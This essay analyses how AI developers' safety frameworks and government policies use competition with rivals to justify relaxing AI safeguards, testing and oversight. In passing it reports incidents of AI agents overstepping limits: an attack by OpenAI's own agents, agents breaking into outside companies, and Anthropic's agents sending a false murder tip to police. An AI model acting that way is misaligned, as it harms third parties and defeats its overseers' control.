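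The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the framework's High standard "super vague" and says it is unclear what level of assurance would suffice. If outsiders cannot tell what full safeguards would look like, they also cannot tell how far OpenAI has departed from them.

### How far safeguards could fall

Suppose three developers block 90%, 80% and 50% of attempts to misuse their models, and a newcomer releases a comparable model that blocks only 20%. If all three had a clause like section 4.3, each could drop to 21% and still meet its duty to stay more protective than the newcomer. The most careful developer could give up most of its protection and still truthfully claim to be safer than the newcomer.

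Which models attackers use determines whether the condition on overall risk would prevent this. The table compares attackers who spread their attempts evenly across models with attackers who all pick the weakest model.

| Situation | Safeguard levels | Blocked if attackers spread out | Blocked if all pick the weakest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the newcomer | 90, 80, 50 | 73% | 50% |
| Newcomer arrives | 90, 80, 50, 20 | 60% | 20% |
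| Most careful developer relaxes | 21, 80, 50, 20 | 43% | 20% |
| All three relax | 21, 21, 21, 20 | 21% | 20% |

If every attacker has already moved to the newcomer's model, the other three developers can relax their safeguards without making anything worse. If attackers are spread across the four models, relaxing raises the share of attempts that succeed from 40% to 79%, and developers who assess the change honestly should reject it. But a developer could still lower its safeguards gradually. Each time one of the four lowers them by one percentage point, the share of successful attempts rises by only a quarter of a point, which the developer could easily call not meaningful. After 69 such steps, a developer that started at 90% would be at 21%.

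Weak safeguards on a mediocre model are a poor reason to weaken those on a much better one. Attackers look for capable models as well as weak safeguards, and two models above the same threshold may differ greatly in skill. Kimi K3's hacking tests showed that the gap can be large even between well-known models.

Section 4.3 also has no expiry date. If the newcomer withdrew its model, it would not expressly require the other three to restore their old safeguards, and a second newcomer at 10% would allow them to fall to 11%. A fixed minimum would stop the decline. Anthropic has promised a minimum for safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, but its policy has also moved away from stronger promises.

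### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more capable, and committed the company to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time.

That commitment always had an exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, traces it to a footnote that let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a "clearly bad actor" was scaling so recklessly that it was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe, which AI could help to stop. In October 2024 Anthropic broadened the exception to cover competition. It could now also lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's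 thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection.

| Version | Date | Main changes affecting safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Pause commitment, with an exception for an extreme emergency |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Broader exception for careless rivals; longer interval between full assessments |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | New capability thresholds; no more promise to define tests for the next level in advance |
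| 2.2 | May 2025 | Sophisticated insiders excluded from the ASL-3 security standard |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Pause commitment dropped; some duties to delay now depend on competitors |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Anthropic says it may also pause in other cases |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | More power for an outside trust over external review |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
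| 3.4 | July 2026 | Revised threshold for automated research; unredacted reports guaranteed to fewer staff |

Some of these changes were unrelated to competition. Anthropic lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six because it had found that the shorter interval made tests frequent at the expense of thoroughness. It excluded sophisticated insiders from the security standard, arguing that the relevant threats did not depend much on them.

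Competition became the central reason in version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which dropped the company's pause commitment. The policy describes a collective action problem, in which each party's safety depends on what the others do. If one developer paused to build safeguards while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had "not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for, so it gave up the commitment because of a forecast.

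The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends to the whole industry. On its own, the company will maintain at least its ASL-3 protections against people seeking help with chemical or biological weapons. These include filters on the model's inputs and outputs, access controls and security measures. It will also publish a Risk Report every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals it does not treat as hard commitments.

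Anthropic's recommendations to industry are more demanding than its own commitments. Developers of the most capable models should make a strong argument that using a model or stealing its weights would not make anyone, including a team backed by a leading state, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. That would probably require Security Level 4, a standard from the research organisation RAND for protection against state-level attackers. Anthropic intends to promote these standards but no longer promises to meet them alone.

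### When Anthropic must delay

Anthropic's duties to delay are in an appendix on competitors. Two of them apply only to "highly capable" models, a very high bar. In the July 2026 version, Anthropic counts a model as highly capable if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company will also consider the threshold met if AI progress doubles in speed and automated research is a plausible cause. The appendix covers three scenarios:

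| Scenario | Evidence needed | What Anthropic will do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic leads | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Delay as needed to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors are careful | Strong evidence that all competitors with such models, now or soon, can make a strong safety case | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay until it can |
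| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that it is a significant improvement and would cost Anthropic no more | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The appendix requires Anthropic to delay only if the company has clear evidence that it leads. If Anthropic finished a highly capable model without knowing how far OpenAI had got, the appendix would not require it to wait. Under the 2023 policy, the pause commitment would have stayed in force in that situation, because Anthropic would have needed grounds to use the exception.

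The duty also takes stronger evidence to begin than to end. Anthropic needs clear evidence of its lead before the duty begins, but the duty ends as soon as the company stops believing the lead is significant. A rumour about a rival's model could change that belief. Clear evidence of a lead will often be hard to find, since OpenAI can follow an Anthropic release within weeks.

The two duties to delay also leave a gap. If Anthropic is level with a rival that has poor safeguards, it does not clearly lead and its competitors are not all careful, so neither duty applies. The race models predict the most pressure to cut corners in this situation. Since April 2026 the policy has included a statement that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix does not cover, but the company can still decide not to pause.

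In the appendix, Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its best judgement. Some uncertainty is unavoidable because a developer cannot inspect its rivals' secret projects. But a policy still has to specify what happens when the evidence is missing, and this one mostly allows development to continue.

The definition of "highly capable" matters for the same reason. In February, the test was whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. The July revision clarified that Anthropic would not count cases where AI tools sped up research but other obstacles cancelled out the gain. This is a reasonable way to identify runaway acceleration, but it also means that a model could contribute greatly to research without triggering either duty to delay, unless it could also replace the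 research staff.

### What Anthropic must disclose and who must approve

Anthropic may also go ahead with a risky model on the ground that other developers' systems make the added danger relatively small. If it judges the industry's absolute level of risk to be high and relies even partly on this argument, its Risk Report must also cover

- how its models and safeguards compare with those of relevant competitors,
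- how that comparison affected its assessment,
- what benefits come from keeping its models available or advancing the frontier, and
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

This is more than OpenAI requires of itself in section 4.2. The duty to describe benefits is especially useful, because a developer's own point of risk should be weighed against them. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model's marginal contribution is limited. In the five-developer example, each company would have to acknowledge the total of five points before describing its own share as one.

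Normally Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve a Risk Report and then inform the board. If marginal risk plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both explicitly approve it. The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect some of its directors. Partial reliance on marginal risk triggers only the four disclosures, although Williams and Freund describe the board and trust's approval as necessary in that case too.

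The policy does not define what counts as a major role. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgement calls on how to interpret the policy, and so may judge whether a decision the officer made with the chief executive needs approval. The board and the trust receive every Risk Report and could object, but only after the chief executive and the officer have approved it.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the European code

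Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have adopted similar frameworks since 2023. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework presents some measures as recommendations to the whole industry, because they would do much less good if only one company adopted them. Google DeepMind warned that its own adoption of these measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar protocols. This condition is broader than OpenAI's clause because it does not require the company to confirm a rival's conduct or stay safer than the rival.

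In its February 2025 framework, Meta promised to stop developing a model if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario and Meta could not reduce the risk enough. The word "uniquely" makes this threshold depend on what other companies' models can do. If one of them already made the same attack possible, Meta could argue that its own model was not unique in doing so. Meta's model might then never cross the threshold, so Meta would not have to waive a safeguard or announce that it had done so.

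xAI's August 2025 framework contains a fixed limit: its models should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries on dangerous subjects. The number does not change when a rival performs worse, although xAI can revise the framework. A fixed limit is easier to check than a comparison with competitors, but a figure of one in 20 could still be too lenient for the most dangerous questions.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, helps companies show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter commits signatories to setting criteria for acceptable systemic risk and proceeding only if their models meet them. A provider may do less testing if its model is at least as safe as a well-understood reference model. This is different from letting a provider lower its safeguards because a rival has none. But signatories write their own criteria,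 so one of them might try to include rivals' conduct in its definition of acceptable risk. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

OpenAI and Anthropic now keep their legal compliance frameworks separate from their voluntary policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which addresses European and Californian rules, has its own section on deciding whether a systemic risk is acceptable. The separation limits the effect of a competitor clause, because a company cannot use its voluntary policy to excuse itself from the law. However, it may also let a developer weaken the voluntary policy without changing anything a regulator could enforce.

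### Whether anyone has used a competitor clause

No developer is publicly known to have lowered its safeguards under one of these clauses. In July 2026 Anthropic kept its statement that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. OpenAI would have to publicly acknowledge any use of section 4.3, so the lack of an announcement suggests that it hasn't used that section. Section 4.2 lets rivals' deployments influence a decision without a separate announcement, so the lack of one is not evidence of whether OpenAI has used it.

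In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update its safety framework before any of its models became Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that a rewrite was still under way. On 1 September, OpenAI designated its Astra model as its first Critical model in cybersecurity, but still linked to the April 2025 version of the framework. That version calls for OpenAI to halt development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, but doesn't describe them.

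OpenAI did not cite weaker rivals as a reason to do less. In August it required its strictest security for work involving Astra and extended monitoring to all of Astra's use of tools. If a monitoring alert suggests that a model has broken a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had also introduced safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It acknowledged that the new requirements slowed its releases. These measures followed an attack by OpenAI's own agents, so they do not show what the company would do if a rival were about to overtake it.

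Companies can also relax their policies more simply by removing a category of risk, which requires no evidence about a rival. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its framework, arguing that the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm and needed other kinds of response. thezvi disagreed in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, writing that a need for wider social responses "does not get OpenAI off the hook". Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite left out radiological and nuclear risks, and Williams and Freund found no explanation for the omission in the policy.

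### The argument over Anthropic's change

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 at Anthropic, says its biggest change is the move away from implied promises to pause. One of the company's arguments for this change is that the old policy gave it a reason not to find that a model had crossed a threshold, since that finding could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. A company may be more honest about a high risk if reporting it doesn't automatically force the company to stop.

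The new policy creates a similar incentive. Anthropic can avoid the four extra disclosures by judging that the industry's risk is not high, and can avoid needing approval from its board and trust by judging that marginal risk played only a minor role. This incentive should be weaker, though, because writing a few more pages or asking the board is much less burdensome than pausing.

Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to the change, and they still think it makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They point out that a pause would have warned governments more credibly than a report that calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies deployment. But they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and the exception for careless rivals had already made the promise conditional. The pauses of 2026 complicate that assessment. Anthropic held back higher-risk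 training for several weeks without any public sign that its competitor clause required it to, which suggests that developers can pause briefly even when rivals are close, but does not show that Anthropic would accept a long pause.

On balance, Williams and Freund came to prefer the new policy to a promise Anthropic would not keep. They compare three options: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the exception, or drop it and explain why. They favour dropping it because using the exception would tempt Anthropic to claim that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. But Anthropic could have kept the promise and tightened the exception, for instance by requiring documentation of a careless rival's progress and the agreement of the board and trust before using it. Anthropic would then have borne the burden of proof, though it would still have been tempted to understate its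 marginal risk, as it is under the current policy.

The loss of trust is harder to answer. Many people had understood the pause commitment as binding, and Williams and Freund say that Anthropic failed to correct them. It is better for the company to be candid about the limits of a promise than to pretend, but it could have been equally candid in 2023. The credibility of its new promises depends partly on how it behaves when they become hard to keep.

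The collective-action argument is weakest for security. Protecting model weights from theft benefits a company even if its rivals do not do the same, and it becomes more valuable to Anthropic if a rival might overtake it. Yet Security Level 4 is now only a recommendation. Karnofsky answers that the ASL-3 protections already took great effort and that even higher standards, such as Level 5, are not currently possible. This may well be right, but it is an argument about effort and feasibility that would apply even if Anthropic had no competitors. The company has kept its existing protections and plans ambitious research into stronger ones.

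Many developers modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, so they may copy the weaker promises without the new reports. Williams and Freund think the Risk Reports and the Roadmap partly make up for the lost commitment, and hope that rivals will adopt them too. They also welcome the promise to match better safeguards at similar cost, since it could encourage developers to compete on safety. In the example with levels of 90, 80 and 50, a developer at 50 with such a promise would try to reach 90, rather than fall to 21, if the better safeguards cost it no more than they cost its rival. However, Anthropic does not promise to delay a release until it has matched the better safeguards.

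Critics also object that most of the evidence comes from Anthropic itself. The company sets its own goals, grades its progress and decides what to redact. It must obtain an outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and omits information that a reasonable safety researcher would need, or, since April 2026, if the trust asks for one. Anthropic answers that no established organisations do this kind of work. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic could help create such organisations by committing to use them. Anthropic later agreed to work with embedded outside evaluators, which is a step in that direction.

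If the problem is collective action, the obvious remedy is a rule that binds every developer. Williams and Freund argued in early 2026 that Anthropic was not pressing for regulation as hard as its own reasoning required. Karnofsky thought sufficient regulation unlikely. Amodei's November proposal for federal legislation partly answers Williams and Freund's objection. Such a law would remove the collective-action argument among American companies, but it would not bind developers in China, so a company or a government could still cite them to justify an exception.

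## How governments have used competition to relax AI rules

Anthropic dropped its pause commitment partly because it could not bind its rivals. A government can bind every developer in its territory, but since January 2025 several governments have cited competition as a reason for fewer rules. The table lists the main American and European acts. Two of them, the June 2026 testing order and the September accord, added voluntary measures and removed nothing, but competition influenced how demanding those measures are.

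| Date | Act | Effect on safety requirements | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Repeal of Biden's AI order; Executive Order 14179 | Ended developers' duty to report safety tests to the government | American dominance in AI |
| July 2025 | AI Action Plan, "Winning the Race" | Told agencies to look for rules to revise or repeal | A race for global dominance |
| December 2025 | Order against state AI laws | Began federal challenges to state rules | A patchwork of laws could stifle the industry |
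| January 2026 | Pentagon AI strategy | Let a new board waive internal requirements | A military race |
| June 2026 | Executive Order 14409 | Created voluntary testing, after Trump rejected an earlier draft | Security, without endangering the lead over China |
| July 2026 | EU Omnibus | Delayed duties for high-risk systems | Late technical standards; competitiveness |
| August 2026 | Framework for the June order | Exempted open-weight models | None published |
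| September 2026 | White House accord | Added voluntary promises | Self-policing in place of regulation |

### The Biden order and the state laws

According to *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024), the Biden administration began in January 2024 to require developers of the most powerful AI systems to report their safety tests to the government. The Defense Production Act is a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence.

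Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which made it national policy to "sustain and enhance" America's dominance in AI and told officials to undo measures that stood in the way. He published no estimate of how much the reporting duty had delayed developers. Biden's order required them to report their results but not to wait for approval, so it is unlikely to have delayed releases by much. Critics of Biden's order had a stronger argument when they questioned whether Congress had meant a wartime production statute to cover routine reports from software companies. If they were right, the duty lacked a proper legal basis regardless of competition with China.

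Some federal testing continued. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes agreements under which Anthropic and OpenAI gave a federal standards agency access to major new models before and after release. The agreements did not include every frontier developer or provide for telling the public about the tests.

The Action Plan of July 2025 declared that the United States was in a race for global dominance in AI. It recommended that agencies revise or repeal federal rules that hindered AI, and officials were to ask businesses which rules held them back. That is a sensible way to learn how rules burden businesses, but businesses have little reason to describe the harm those rules prevent. The plan also recommended that agencies steer AI funding away from states with burdensome laws. It was not simply a plan to deregulate, because it also called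 for the government to evaluate frontier models for national security risks.

In December 2025 Trump issued an order targeting state AI rules. According to the Los Angeles Times, he argued that a patchwork of state rules could stifle the industry. This argument does not depend on foreign competition, because fifty different reporting forms would waste developers' time even if China had no AI industry. A federal rule as strict as the strictest state's would remove the duplication without reducing protection. Trump's order asked officials to propose a national framework to Congress, but it did not itself replace any state protections that government lawyers might succeed in removing.

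The Justice Department then joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The law concerns bias in decisions such as hiring and lending. Striking it down would save companies some compliance work, but the law has little to do with who builds the most capable model. States kept legislating, and Illinois passed its audit law seven months after Trump's order.

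### The testing order Trump cancelled and then signed

By the spring of 2026 the administration itself wanted to test frontier models before release. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) reports that officials sped up their work on AI policy because Anthropic's Mythos model had proved so good at finding weaknesses in computer networks. On 21 May, Trump was due to sign an order setting up voluntary reviews. According to Lawfare, the White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was to begin, when some invited executives were already flying to Washington.

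Trump postponed signing an executive order on AI, saying that the United States was leading China and everybody else and that he did not want "to do anything that's going to get in the way of that lead" (Associated Press, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*, 2026). *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that he called the lead "very substantial" and thought the order "could have been a blocker". He did not say how many months the lead was, how long the order's reviews would delay a release, or how large the lead would have to be for him to sign. Fortune (2026) reported that technology billionaires had lobbied him against the order, which doesn't make his argument wrong but makes it more important to ask for these figures.

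On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, a revised version of the order he had rejected. David Sacks, by then no longer his AI adviser, wrote that the review period had fallen from 90 days to 30. He called this "a game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying releases. At the time of the signing, Fortune (2026) could not establish how far the new order differed from the rejected one, so the 90-day figure comes mainly from Sacks.

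The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) allows a developer to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. A public launch could come later still, although many news reports described the period as a month before public release. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the scheme covers, using a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities, so a model that was dangerous only because of its knowledge of biology would not qualify. The order also rules out using its testing provisions to create a mandatory licence. Ten days later, though, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before foreigners could use two of its models.

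Sacks's figure makes his claim easy to check. Chinese models are probably four to nine months behind American ones, so a 90-day wait would use up between a third and three-quarters of the gap, and a 30-day wait at most a quarter. That difference matters if the developer stops work for the whole review, but if its researchers carry on with the next model, the wait mainly delays sales. A developer that would lose too much by waiting could also refuse to take part, because both versions were voluntary.

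Sacks did not discuss what a shorter review might miss. One of GPT-4's testers took two months to find some of the model's dangerous capabilities, which would have been possible in a 90-day review but not in a 30-day one.

### The exemption for open-weight models

Officials presented the framework for these reviews to AI companies on 4 August. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but does not clearly define either term. During the review, developers limit their own employees' access to the model, keep it in a high-security environment and log everyone who uses it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Tests on a nearly finished model are more accurate, but waiting until then rules out one of the easiest ways to save time, letting testers start before training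 ends.

The framework excludes open-weight models and expressly places no restrictions on them after release. Axios did not report that the exclusion was limited to American models, although a Chinese developer would be unlikely to volunteer for an American review anyway. Forlini (2026) reported that the White House did not plan to publish the framework, so the public has neither its wording nor an official reason for the exclusion.

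One of two reasons commentators have suggested for excluding open models is practical. *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026), an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues that open and closed models have different life cycles and security properties, and that putting both through the same checkpoint would create paperwork without protecting the public equally. The argument has some merit, because secure storage and access logs make little sense for a model that anyone will soon be able to download, and outsiders can test an open model as soon as it is released.

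Once an open model is released, its developer can no longer withdraw it, and users can remove its safeguards, so a review before release matters more for an open model than for a closed one. A month's warning would also help hospitals and banks fix the weaknesses the model could find.

The other suggested reason is competition. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* speculates that the administration wants more American open models after the attention that Chinese ones have received. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai similarly argues that open models draw developers around the world to build on American technology, and that the lack of a checkpoint lets those models spread faster. Developers of closed models face delays and a risk to their secrets, but passing a test may help them win government contracts.

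If this is the reason, the race is mainly a contest for users, the kind of race in which coming second does the least harm. A supporter could reply that if the world builds its software on Chinese models, Beijing will gain influence as well as sales. That concern is reasonable, but it does not require such a broad exemption. The order already applies only to models that the National Security Agency designates as having cyber skills above its threshold, so the exemption affects only open models that exceed it, which are the ones most worth testing.

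Nvidia, which sells chips to developers of both kinds of model, took part in the meetings. Its chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, an advocate of open models, had met Trump and the commerce secretary the week before, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). That meeting shows he had access, but not that he asked for the exemption or obtained it. Administration officials were not firmly committed to the exemption either, since they told companies at the same August meeting that they were considering whether to add open-weight models (Mitchell, *SCOOP*, 2026).

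### The Pentagon's January 2026 memorandum

The US Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, has made the race claim more bluntly. Its secretary, Pete Hegseth, set out its AI strategy in a memorandum on 9 January (Department of War, 2026). He called military AI a race "for the foreseeable future", concluded that "speed wins", and then wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

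This is the fourth premise of the race argument, that staying ahead prevents more harm than relaxing the rules adds, and Hegseth asserted it for every system the department might use. He did not define "alignment", which officials use to mean agreement between offices as well as in its AI sense. If he meant the first, he was complaining about slow committees, which is much less alarming. In either case, he did not estimate the two risks he was comparing.

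The strategy's public text also gives no figures on a rival's progress. It names no rival country and describes the United States as having a lead to build on. Hegseth refers to a classified annex covering special initiatives that the department will also speed up. The annex might contain intelligence about China, but the public text does not describe the annex as evidence for the strategy.

Several orders follow from the claim. The department must be able to deploy new commercial models within 30 days of their public release. Its Chief Digital and AI Office must measure how fast the priority projects deploy AI and rank other projects by "speed and impact". The public text does not set a matching measure of errors or accidents. Contracts for AI services must allow "any lawful use". In *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, the law firm Holland & Knight expects this requirement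 to conflict with companies' common safety guardrails and use policies.

Hegseth also shifted the burden of proof to officials who want to withhold data. An office that refuses a data request from the Chief Digital and AI Office must explain why within seven days to the under secretary for research and engineering, who can overrule it or refer the matter upwards. This may be a fair response to departments that hoard information, and the memorandum keeps the security rules on who may see it. But it does not require a similar justification from officials who want to skip a test.

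A Pentagon official can go to a new Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the things that could block progress, and told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". The public text sets no standard of proof for a waiver, no expiry date and no duty to publish it. Civilian agencies must put their reasons in writing and usually publish a summary, but those rules do not cover national security systems. By contrast, in March 2026 the department required any unit that hoped to keep using Anthropic's banned tools to submit a risk plan and show that no viable alternative existed, according to Reuters' *Pentagon Opens Door to Anthropic Use Beyond 6-Month Phaseout* (2026).

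*The AI Acquisition Nexus* (2026), by Courtney, a Navy lieutenant, explains that three weeks before the memorandum, Congress had passed a defence act requiring a policy on AI cybersecurity and a team to draw up testing procedures and security requirements for AI models. The Board cannot waive those duties, because it can waive only non-statutory requirements. It can presumably waive the department's own testing manual, which requires government testers to use data independent of the data the contractor trained its model on. Without that rule, a model could pass a test because its training data included the answers.

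### The criticism and the department's defence

*Governance as a “Blocker”* (2026), a law comment from George Washington University, argues that the memorandum wrongly assumes more oversight means less speed, and that it turns oversight from a baseline into "a negotiable exception". Its main concern is that the memorandum asks officials to exercise more discretion while retirements, buyouts and job cuts reduce their numbers. Congress's audit office found a similar shortage elsewhere in the department, in the office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI, which had filled three of its ten posts in February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

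Hegseth argues that delay is itself dangerous. He said the department now treats obstacles such as testing and contracting rules as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences" (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*). Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for the Board, told DefenseScoop that the department would obey existing laws and regulations while it sped up. At a House hearing later in the year, he warned that soldiers would "pay the price in combat" if America lost its technological advantage (Rev's *Military Innovation Hearing*). Cameron Stanley, who heads the Chief Digital and AI Office, told the same hearing that China had invested more than $300 billion in energy and computing for AI. Stanley's figure is a fact about a rival, which the memorandum lacked, but it doesn't show how far China has got or how much time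 an American test takes.

The department's best evidence concerns its own procedures. Courtney reports that the armed services routinely take three to six months or longer to authorise software for use on their networks, so a commercial model could be out of date before service members were allowed to use it. Michael said that 1.4 million people had used the department's new AI platform within five months, compared with about 80,000 who had used AI in the whole department before. These figures show that the old system was slow and that demand was high, but not which requirements caused the delay or whether the new users got reliable answers.

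Much of that delay looks avoidable without waivers. In Courtney's example, the Air Force certifies an AI system that predicts when aircraft engines need maintenance, and the Navy wants to adapt it for ships' turbines. The Navy's testers would start again and would not have to read the Air Force's results. A common standard for evidence would let them repeat only the tests that differ at sea. Courtney points out that the Board cannot provide such a standard, because it deals with obstacles case by case after they arise.

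Removing barriers has also not brought all the results that Hegseth wanted. In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026), Kane and Chaudhry accept that many of the barriers were "long overdue for removal". But the department missed its own July deadline for showing that its priority projects worked, and had said nothing about their status by mid-August. Kane and Chaudhry blame a lack of staff, infrastructure and policy for evaluating models. In May the department increased the number of companies whose models could run on its most secret networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in its capacity to test them. A presidential memorandum in June made assurance, meaning that systems are reliable and controllable, one of four priorities, but did not fund it or make any office responsible for it.

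Kane and Chaudhry add that a hurried evaluation can slow adoption. Leading models give false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions on one benchmark, so a soldier needs to know which tasks a model handles badly. If testing has not identified those tasks, soldiers will either trust the model too much or stop using it. Kane and Chaudhry also think that military advantage depends more on how widely a force uses a technology than on who fields the newest version first. If they are right, a few weeks of testing would reduce that advantage much less than the 30-day target implies.

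Representative Sara Jacobs also noted at the hearing that some military AI tools fall outside the testing rules even without a waiver. The department's directive on autonomous weapons requires rigorous testing, but it doesn't cover tools such as the Maven Smart System, which helps identify targets before a human decides to strike. American forces used Maven in a campaign against Iran that hit more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. Stanley replied that the department already had robust policies on lethal force and that his office viewed AI like "any other technology".

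No waiver granted by the Board is publicly known. Kane and Chaudhry describe barriers that the department has cleared but do not identify any individual waiver. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the Board has removed duplicate forms or a test that would have found a dangerous fault.

### The European Union's delay

The EU's July 2026 amendments to its AI Act, known as the Omnibus, postponed duties for high-risk systems. The delay is 16 months for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and 12 months for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Supporters gave two reasons for the delay, and testing them requires different evidence.

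One argument for relaxing the EU's AI Act was that companies could not yet be confident they were complying. The Act lets a company demonstrate compliance by following European technical standards, but the bodies responsible for writing them missed their 2025 deadline. Without the standards, a company would have had to guess what regulators would accept. Anyone can check this argument by looking at which standards exist, and it does not depend on Europe having competitors.

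Competitiveness was another argument for delaying the European Union's AI Act. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, warned in a 2024 report for the European Commission that Europe was falling behind the United States and China, partly because of regulation. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause in the act. The Commission publicly refused that month, then proposed a delay in November.

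The final dates do not fully fit either the readiness argument or the competitiveness argument. The Commission wanted the duties to start once the standards were ready, or on a latest possible date if they never were, but legislators chose fixed dates. This gave companies certainty, but the duties will not start early even if the standards are ready early. If the standards are late again, the readiness argument for another delay will be as strong as it was in 2026. The competitiveness argument could be made whether or not the standards are ready, and Europe could be behind for decades.

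Competition is also the weaker reason for this delay. The rules apply to American and Chinese companies that sell in the EU, so postponing them helps foreign suppliers as well as European ones. Compliance is a heavier burden for small firms, but that is a reason to help those firms rather than to delay the rules for everyone. The Omnibus also left in place the duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, including the evaluations required since August 2025, even though a race for the most advanced AI would put the most pressure on those duties. The delay instead makes job applicants and borrowers, who have little to do with that race, wait longer for safeguards such as human oversight.

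### The September accord and the move towards incident reporting

In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, six companies promised to adopt internal controls, risk reviews, audits and outside evaluations, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The accord did not relax any requirement. Trump praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing". Two weeks earlier he had dismissed calls for stricter control and warned voters not to "kill the Golden Goose".

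Leading companies also made voluntary promises under Biden. Those included specific guidelines for tests and transparency reports, which the new accord lacks, according to Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission quoted in an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times. So the accord commits companies to less than the Biden-era promises did, although neither is legally binding, and it came after a summer in which AI agents broke into outside companies.

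Those incidents soon led the administration to be stricter with AI developers. On 4 October Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Within a week the group declared that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the group's warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The White House also called notification "not optional" after Anthropic disclosed that its agents had sent a false tip about a murder to a police website in Philadelphia.

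These statements did not create a new legal duty. On 17 October Clayton was still considering whether to make reporting mandatory, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. He wanted the government to stay informed without "holding people back". Under its reported charter, the group is to study a legal duty to report breaches and hacking, as well as the consequences of excessive regulation (Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*). Emil Michael, the official responsible for the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board, is one of the group's three vice-chairs, so he is also helping to decide what companies should report.

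The administration also reversed itself on foreign testing. It had asked American developers not to give Britain's AI Security Institute new models before release. In October, Reuters cited a Telegraph report that the administration had withdrawn the request. Developers can again have a second government evaluate their models before release.

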